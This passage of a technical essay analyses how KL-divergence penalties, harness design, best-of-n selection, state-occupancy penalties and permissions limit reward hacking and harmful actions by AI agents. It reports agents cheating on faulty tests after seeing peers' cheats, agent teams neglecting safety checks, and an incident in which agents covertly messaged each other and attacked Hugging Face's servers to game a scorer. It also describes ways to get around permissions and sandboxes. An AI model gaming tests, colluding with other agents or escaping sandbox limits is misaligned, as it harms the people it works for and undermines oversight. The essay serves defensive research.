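The penalty discourages programs that the reference model would almost never write. If the reference model would write a script that wipes the shop's backups once in a million tasks, always writing one adds 13.8 nats to the divergence. At β = 0.1, this adds 1.38 to the penalty, more than the reward of 1 for a successful run. At the more usual β = 0.001, it adds 0.014.

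The divergence penalty probably protects better against elaborate attacks than against simple destruction. Code that breaks into a database server may contain long stretches of tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, and each of those tokens adds to the total divergence. Deleting a folder takes one command that appears in millions of harmless scripts, so nearly all of the divergence comes from using it at the wrong moment.

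The amount of restraint depends on the reference model, and newer models aren't always stricter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-using agent, without the extra safeguards it has in production. The model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Those tests concern harm that a user requests, rather than harm that nobody requested. Still, a developer who used such a model as the reference would also be anchoring to its readiness to comply.

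Code can also be read before it runs. The KL term doesn't capture the difference between the two 200-token scripts, but a programmer can easily see that one adds up a column and the other keeps the highest of a million forecasts, and would then check whether the forecast is sound. The model that read the code in PostTrainBench caught agents in much this way, sometimes helped by the agents' own comments describing what they were doing.

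Reading the code also has limits. Opus 4.5 wrote a filter to keep test problems out of its training data by searching for more than 70 of HumanEval's function names. The filter would have missed the names ending in "_custom" that Opus 4.6 later used. Similarly, the line that loads BFCL's "train" portion doesn't show that the file contains the test, so a reader would have to open the file to find out.

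## What is left of the penalty after deployment?

The divergence penalty is computed during training, not after deployment. Its only remaining effect is in the model's weights, which stayed near the reference on average over the training tasks. The developer then gives the model new instructions, new tools and sometimes other agents to interact with, and its behaviour can change considerably even though its weights do not. The harness may also choose among the model's outputs, which moves the agent's behaviour further from the reference in a way that no training penalty measures.

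### A training term and a running system

A deployed agent runs without a reward or a β, and normally without the reference model used for comparison during training. If the online shop's agent writes a command that the reference model would write one time in a million, the harness runs it like any other command.

A developer could keep the reference model running and add up the log ratios while the agent works. The decoding method that limits copyrighted text does something similar, with a fixed limit in nats. But this requires running a second model at every token, and the sum would still leave out whatever the agent's programs do.

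The guarantee also compares the two models in the same context. Let c be a context from training and c′ one from deployment. Training limits the difference between π(· | c) and π_ref(· | c), but the shop's owner cares whether the agent's behaviour in c′ is still like the behaviour that made people trust the reference model in c.

Before any training under the penalty, a model's policy and its reference have the same weights, so the divergence between them is zero in every context. Suppose this model deletes valid payments in one run out of a million when it is instructed to ask before each change, and in 5% of runs when it is instructed to finish without bothering the owner. The change of instructions raises the rate of harm fifty-thousandfold, but the divergence is zero under both sets. If training had caused the same rise under unchanged instructions, the divergence would have been at least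 about 0.5 nats.

A trained model's policy may also be further from the reference in c′ than it ever was in c. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a model given alignment training inside one scaffold (another word for a harness) may still behave in undesired ways inside another.

### New tools, longer runs and text from strangers

A new tool can give the same behaviour different consequences. Suppose that during training the agent sometimes tried to delete old records, and the practice database always rejected the command. The reference model tried this about as often, so the log ratios were near zero. When the owner gives the agent write access, the same command deletes the records.

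A small risk at each step adds up over a longer run, just as it does across a larger team of subagents. If each step has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of doing damage, the chance of damage is 0.5% in a 50-step run and 33% in a run with the 4,000 steps that Chenchen Zhang reports for Kimi K2.6. A model that passed every test on short tasks may therefore be unsafe on long ones, even if it makes each decision in the same way.

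The shop's agent also reads text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, such as customer emails, product reviews and web pages, and anyone can add to it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful answers into a model's context as demonstrations, evidence, the assistant's own earlier replies, or tool output. With one Gemini model, the demonstration format raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 30 to 32 percentage points. Several other models showed no such gap. The effect of harmful text therefore depends on how the harness presents it and which model reads it, and a divergence measured on clean training tasks gives no information about how either factor matters.

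### The same model in another harness

Researchers have measured the effect of the harness by holding the weights fixed and swapping the software around them. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four OpenAI models into five harnesses built for scientific work. They sent each combination 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful, three times each, and counted a request as a failure if at least one of the three replies gave harmful help. On its own, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests. The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with the same model without the harness, when nobody disguised the request:

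| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

The newest model, GPT-6 Luna, hardly changed, which is encouraging. But when an attacker rewrote each request in response to the model's replies, the attacks succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of a harness cause the change. It could be the instructions, the extra context, the tools or the repeated calls.

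Harness effects are smaller in ordinary office work. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated bank with rules adapted from EU law and ran four open models through 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. One Qwen model, however, scored 93.6% in a harness where a second copy of the model reviewed each action, and 82.1% in one where it had to look up the bank's rules with a search tool. It was the most compliant of the four models in the first harness and the least compliant in the second. Another model showed no detectable difference between harnesses. The test for whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of significance, so this contrast is only suggestive.

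Huyut's results also show that harmless changes to the context can affect how often agents break the rules. Agents broke them in 17.1% of cases when the search tool returned no relevant rule, compared with 10.3% when it returned one. Adding eighty harmless entries of customer history raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%.

Studies disagree about how much the harness matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models answering directly and through three scaffolds, and according to Huyut the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. But the comparison used question-answering tests, which may miss differences in what agents do. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which scores the values that agents act on, found that changing the harness could shift a model's scores about as much as switching to a model from another family, and that one harness could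 shift two models in opposite directions. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the harness affected the safety of stronger coding models more than that of weaker ones, whereas in Lee and colleagues' tests with plain requests the newest model was the steadiest. There doesn't seem to be a rule for predicting the effect in a new combination of model and harness.

### Choosing the best of many samples

A harness can also change an agent's behaviour by discarding most of its output. Suppose the shop's agent has to write a program that matches refunds to payments. With *best-of-n sampling* at n = 16, the harness has the model write 16 versions, scores each with a set of tests and keeps the best one. The owner sees only the selected versions, which follow a different distribution from the model's single answers.

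The formula from the settings search, log n − (n − 1)/n, applies here too, and it has a short derivation. Give each possible answer a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The density for a single answer is 1, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners:

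∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 1.8 nats, and for n = 100 it is 3.6. The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have used it as an exact value. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one of them scores higher. The best of 100 samples is then almost certain to be the higher-scoring answer, but the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the model already gave that answer half the time. The formula is close to exact when the model almost never writes the same answer twice, as with long programs.

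A harness can also select repeatedly without changing any weights, as AlphaEvolve does when it searches for programs. Beirami and colleagues prove that the bound on divergence grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so 20 rounds of choosing the best of 100 samples allow a divergence of up to about 72 nats.

The last column of the next table shows why it matters. It assumes that one sample in a thousand contains a hack, and that the scorer ranks the hack above every honest answer:

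| Selection | Most divergence it can add (nats) | Chance that a hack wins at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None, one sample | 0 | 0.1% |
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 20 rounds, best of 16 | 37 | 27% |
| 20 rounds, best of 100 | 72 | 86% |

Selection can also magnify a change that training made. Suppose the reference produces a certain hack once in 100,000 tries and the policy produces it once in 100. The developer measures a divergence of 0.06 nats, which looks tiny. If the scorer ranks the hack highest, picking the best of 100 samples returns the hack 63% of the time, and the selected answers are at least 6.6 nats from the reference. That is more than the 3.6 nats that selection can add by itself, because the scorer favors the answers on which the policy had drifted.

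Selection helps when the tests are sound, because it then shifts the output only towards better programs. The best of 16 samples can beat a single sample up to 94% of the time, according to another of Beirami and colleagues' bounds. When the scorer is wrong, selection can cause reward hacking without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this as the case where, beyond some amount of selection, the score and the divergence keep rising while true quality falls.

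A harness could limit reward hacking when it selects among samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-n that favours high scores without straying too far from the reference, on the grounds that unlikely outputs are more often hacks. The reference is the model that produces the samples, which in a deployed agent would be the trained policy. The method would therefore limit how far selection strays from that policy, but it would not correct any drift that occurred during training.

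### Agents that see each other's work

Two studies from November 2026 examined groups of agents built on released models with fixed weights. They show that conduct can change without any change to the weights. Like the comparisons of harnesses, they didn't test a KL term, so they don't show whether an anchor would have helped.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told the agent not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced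 the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw the file, 94% cheated when it contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

By the formula for single events, a change from 4% to 94% requires a divergence of at least 2.8 nats. If training had caused this change while the context stayed fixed, a training penalty would have measured at least that much divergence. But here the two groups of agents had the same weights and read different files. A reference model that read the same text might well have behaved the same way, as with the note in the shop agent's memory file, in which case there would be almost no divergence to penalise.

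In the teams' first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the file was still empty, so their teammates' influence wasn't the only cause. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence. A real company could easily include a similar sentence in its instructions.

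In one experiment, a reviewing model rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. The tendency to cheat also persisted within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%), which suggests that the tendency depended on the earlier context.

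Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

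Cheating depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So cheating doesn't inevitably spread this way, and differences in training may explain some of the resistance. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates in ordinary work could be much lower.

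The second study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. None of the agents cheated or broke a rule. Their main task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set of 100, and nobody else, already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money.

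Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the software caught:

| Model | Team's safety score compared with one agent's (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |

A second task used a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation. Mythos Preview lost the least on this task, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. A developer who tested Mythos Preview only on the recommender would have had no warning of the 59-point drop.

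Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often, since every programmer had one module to write and mostly kept to it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation fits the recommender task less well, because the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of that gap only with Opus 4.7. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements closed most of the gap on both tasks, again without changing any model weights.

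A penalty computed on each agent's text would have been small here, because each programmer agent wrote ordinary code for its own module. The failure was that nobody ran the whole program and checked the result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Something similar happened on a much larger scale, outside a designed experiment, in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The developers meant each agent to work in isolation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, afterwards spent six days on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages through a shared software store. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack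 on Hugging Face's servers.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit did not lead to a solution. They began looking for ways to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how that program worked. Some took assignments from other agents, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They joined partly because they thought the information would be useful to everybody and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

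Messages from other agents are environment tokens, so a divergence penalty would only have compared each agent with a reference model given the same invitation to join the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the models' training included such a penalty, and METR didn't examine the question.

The incident is weaker evidence that context alone can change conduct than the two experiments are, because training may have taught the agents some of what they did in July. These were evaluation runs, but OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

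## Which other constraints reach subagents and code?

Permissions, resource limits and penalties on the states an agent reaches can restrict what subagents and programs do. A divergence penalty on every agent in a team covers the text the subagents write, but not the code they run. Developers can also apply an anchor while the agent is running, although the best-tested examples come from a board game.

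### Penalising the states an agent visits

Suppose the online shop's agent works for 1,000 steps, and at any step it can switch off the check that catches duplicate payments. Once the check is off, it stays off. The reference switches it off with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per step, and the trained policy with a probability of 1 in 100. On average, the check is off for 0.5% of the reference's steps and 90% of the policy's, because this one rare action affects every step after it.

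Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, propose penalising this difference directly. (A later version of the paper is called *Correlated Proxies*.) They define a policy's *occupancy measure* as

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ]

Here s is a state of the environment, a is an action, and the term in braces is 1 whenever the agent takes that action in that state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to 1. The occupancy measure is therefore roughly the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state.

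The next table compares the policy that switches off the check with one that only rewords its text, at 0.05 nats per step. The last column ignores discounting and treats "check on" and "check off" as the only states:

| Change from the reference | Action divergence, whole run (nats) | Action divergence, per step (nats) | Divergence in states visited (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off the check | 5.9 | 0.006 | 4.4 |
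| Rewords every step | 50 | 0.05 | 0 |

An action-level penalty is eight times larger for the harmless rewording, whether the developer adds or averages. The state penalty doesn't apply to the rewording, so a developer can weight it heavily without stopping the agent from learning to write differently. In the same environment, the divergence in visited states never exceeds the action divergence for the whole run. The state penalty applies to changes that have consequences, without being stricter overall.

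### What counts as a state?

For a language model, the benefit of a state penalty depends on how the developer defines a state. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses the usual definition, all the text in the model's context when it picks the next token. With that definition, a state penalty adds nothing to an action penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence over visited states equals the summed action divergence if only one sequence of actions can lead to each state, and this condition holds because the context records every action that led to it. Their proof assumes a deterministic environment, but the equality also holds when tool outputs are random, because the environment's terms cancel.

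A developer therefore has to use a coarser definition based on facts about the outside world, such as the number of payment records, the permissions on the database and the programs still running. The 412 deleted records would then count towards the penalty whether the orchestrator, a subagent or a script deleted them.

Song and Zhu study an agent that picks one of eight safety tests. The divergence over its full replies equals the divergence over the eight choices plus the average divergence over replies that make the same choice. A penalty on the choice alone omits the second term, which is fine if those replies differ only in style, but not if one of them also contains an instruction to another agent.

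### Results against an action-level penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four simulators, where small neural networks controlled merging cars, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a robot that waters tomatoes. Each had a flawed training reward. The insulin reward, for example, measured the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best weight for each penalty, and higher is better:

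| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The difference is clearest in the insulin result, where training with the action penalty couldn't improve on the reference at all, while the occupancy penalties cut the loss by about a third. In the traffic simulator, the gain was small, and a χ² penalty on states alone did worse than the same penalty on actions (−2.18 against −1.29).

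The χ² divergence in the last row is the average of μ_π/μ_ref over the policy's behaviour, minus 1. It is far more sensitive to rare events than the KL divergence because it uses the ratio, not its logarithm. In the earlier example, where an act's frequency rises from once in a billion times to once in a hundred, the KL divergence is 0.15 and the χ² divergence is about 100,000.

It also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over the reference's own behaviour. Measured in standard deviations, the true reward then rises by at least

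(1/r) · [ gain in training reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

With r = 0.6 and a χ² divergence of 1, a gain of 0.9 in the training reward guarantees a gain of 0.17 in the true reward, and a gain below 0.8 guarantees none. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action divergence can offer such a guarantee in general. But their proof uses the average divergence per step, while the ceiling on harmful events described earlier depends on the total divergence.

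The guarantee excludes any policy that visits a state the reference never visits. This is a serious restriction for an agent whose job is to do something new. If the reference never reconciles the shop's accounts correctly, a heavy penalty would discourage the agent from doing so, just as it would discourage disastrous actions.

### Estimating the visits

There is no formula for how often a policy visits each state, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's. Its output estimates the log ratio of the two frequencies. The training software uses this estimate to calculate a penalty, which it subtracts from the reward.

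Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method trained the discriminator too little, so policies still reached states that the reference policy never did. Training it more thoroughly made such visits much rarer but raised total training time from about 7 hours to 37 in the insulin simulator and from 5 to 10 in the traffic simulator. In the insulin and pandemic simulators, the discriminator flagged no states unvisited by the reference policy, whichever policy was tested, but it may simply have missed rare ones. They also point out that the original experiments chose the penalty's weight using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Their own method trains against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation, and it did better than the original in those worst cases.

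Language agents need a remedy for reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned classic safety games into text. In a tomato-watering game, GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 points of visible reward but only 3.4 by the hidden measure of tomatoes watered. Reinforcement learning on smaller models widened the gap between visible and hidden reward across the games. Larger models, finer credit assignment, different prompts, longer histories and a bonus for varied behaviour didn't fix the problem. A penalty on visited states would be a natural next step.

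*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a simpler state-level penalty works with a language model. It penalises an agent each time the environment returns an observation that the agent has already seen. In a household task that required cooling a mug, the agent trained without this penalty kept trying to go to the place where it already was. It received the reply "Nothing happens." in 31 of 50 steps and never cooled the mug. The penalised agent finished in eight steps. The penalty is computed from environment text, which a KL penalty masks out. But it discourages repetition, not departure from a trusted model, so an agent could delete the shop's payments without being penalised.

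*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that uses no reference policy. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it. It scores both copies by the agent's current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. In seven small simulated tasks, the results were close to those of training on the true reward. The method needs starting data that contain no hacks, and every check requires two extra training runs, which would take a great deal of compute for a language model with rollouts of 20,000 tokens.

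### One budget for a whole team

When developers train several agents together, they can penalise each member or the team's joint behaviour. Suppose n agents write texts a₁ to a_n in contexts c₁ to c_n, and each draws its own tokens at random. The probability of all the texts together is then a product, and the log ratio is a sum:

log [P_π(a₁, …, a_n) / P_ref(a₁, …, a_n)] = Σ log [π_i(a_i | c_i) / π_ref,i(a_i | c_i)]

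The average of this over what the team writes is the same sum of the members' divergences that appeared earlier for agents that train together. This is still true if one agent reads another's message before writing, because the message is then part of the reading agent's context.

The contexts matter because agents can coordinate. Suppose two agents each choose between suppliers A and B, and the reference agents choose at random. In the trained team, one agent still chooses at random, but the other reads that choice and copies it. Each agent still picks A half the time, so counting their choices separately reveals no change. But given what the second agent has read, it diverges from its reference by 0.69 nats. A penalty on the team includes this divergence only if its log ratios are computed in the agents' actual contexts.

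The subagents' divergences add up, so a fixed total budget leaves less for each subagent as the team grows. Suppose a team of 100 subagents has a total budget of 1 nat, and each reference subagent would damage the accounts once in a million runs. If one subagent uses the whole budget, its chance of doing damage can reach 9.5%. If the developer instead gives each subagent a fixed share of 0.01 nats, each one's chance can reach only 0.16%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does damage can reach about 14.5%. Individual caps stop any one subagent from becoming very dangerous, but they don't make the team safer than a shared cap does.

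Such a budget also leaves little room for learning. A subagent that writes 8,000 tokens, as in the refund example, could diverge by only about 0.000001 nats per token on average. Computing the penalty also takes a lot of computation, because the reference has to process each subagent's whole context of 50,000 tokens, or five million for the team. A penalty on the orchestrator alone needs none of that text. Penalizing the subagents still wouldn't cover their programs or another company's model.

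### An anchor that acts while the agent runs

The board game Diplomacy provides an early example of separate anchors for several players, and of an anchor used outside training. Up to seven players move armies and fleets at the same time, so a good move depends on what the others will do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a planning method called piKL for a version of the game without messages between players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes each player's goal as

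expected reward − λ_i · KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

where τ_i is the player's anchor, a fixed network that imitates human play, and λ_i is the weight of the penalty. Before a move, the planner repeatedly estimates the value Q of each candidate action against the other players' current strategies and adjusts each strategy in response. If the others' strategies stayed fixed, the best choice would be the anchor's probabilities multiplied by exp(Q/λ) and rescaled, the same tilted form as in training. Here, though, the calculation happens at every turn, in whatever position the game has reached.

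In the 2021 experiments, the planner with λ = 0.1 predicted the moves in 226 human games as accurately as the anchor did, and scored much higher when it played against copies of the anchor. With λ = 0.001, it played at least as strongly as planners without an anchor and matched human moves far better. At least in this game, staying close to human play did little to weaken the planner.

*DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to play Diplomacy, draws on the same method. The decoding method of He and colleagues, described earlier, also anchors a language model while it runs, but it caps divergence at a fixed number of nats instead of penalizing it.

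To see how piKL might work in an ordinary agent, suppose the shop's agent can list the unmatched payments, correct them or delete them. The anchor gives these actions probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and the planner's estimated values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The third estimate is wrong, because the planner's test counts a deleted payment as a solved problem:

| λ | List | Correct | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
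| 0.5 | 83% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 50% | 27% |

Unlike a training penalty, the anchor remains active after deployment. However, it discourages divergence without preventing it, so a wrong estimate can outweigh it when λ is small. The anchor also depends on the reference's probabilities in the current context, which notes from earlier runs can change.

Diplomacy suits this kind of planning because it has fixed rules and a limited set of orders, so a program can simulate the results of each one. An office agent would need a way to list its possible actions and estimate their value without carrying them out. The anchor would also apply only to the choice of a command, not to what the command does.

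### Permissions, budgets and sandboxes

Permissions don't depend on probabilities, training or a reference model, so they still hold if the developer replaces a subagent. If the orchestrator's database account can only read, and the harness never gives a subagent a right that its parent lacks, no subagent can delete a payment through that account. The same limit applies to a script, because an operating system normally runs a program with the rights of the account that started it. It also applies to another company's model, because that model only writes text and the shop's harness carries out the tool calls.

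The obvious drawback is that the agent can't correct the accounts either. A harness could let it edit a copy for the owner to approve. Inherited permissions also fail if the subagent can get around them, such as by using a password in a file it can read, or by going through a second service that has wider rights and accepts its requests. And they don't stop an agent from misusing the rights it does have. A subagent that can read customers' addresses and send messages can still copy the addresses into a message.

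Spending limits cap the size of a loss only if the whole team shares one limit. Suppose the owner allows $500 of refunds a day. If each of 100 subagents gets its own $500 allowance, the team can pay out $50,000 a day. As with a divergence budget, the total has to be fixed before the orchestrator decides how many subagents to start.

Step limits end runs that would otherwise go on indefinitely. In a collection of 84 works up to May 2026, Chenchen Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop, so in practice the harness may have to end the run. But a step limit hardly restricts code, because a script that runs a million forecasts takes only one step.

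A limit on processor time does restrict the search. If each of the shop's profit forecasts takes a hundredth of a second, the full search takes 2.8 hours and, as calculated earlier, almost certainly ends on a faulty combination. With one minute of processor time, the script can try only 6,000 combinations, and the chance that it picks a faulty one falls to about 6%. But the limit would restrict a search with a sound scoring rule just as much.

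Isolated execution restricts which files, networks and machines a program can access. Everything inside a sandbox, including background processes and files left by subagents, can disappear when the run ends. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses multi-step tasks with tools to test a related defence, hardening the environment against shortcuts. Isolation doesn't restrict what people do with the results, so a faulty price list can leave the sandbox as an ordinary file. Isolation also has to cover every shared service, such as the software store that the agents in OpenAI's hacking test used as a message board.

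Written duties apply to any subagent that can follow instructions, whoever trained it. The orchestrator's instructions might say that one agent must test the finished program, report any errors and refuse to hand the program over until someone has fixed them. Such duties closed most of the safety gap in the team experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues. They add some work, and nothing enforces them, so an agent under pressure to finish can ignore them. But they can address failures that restricting permissions would not prevent, such as the missed sepsis cases in those experiments.
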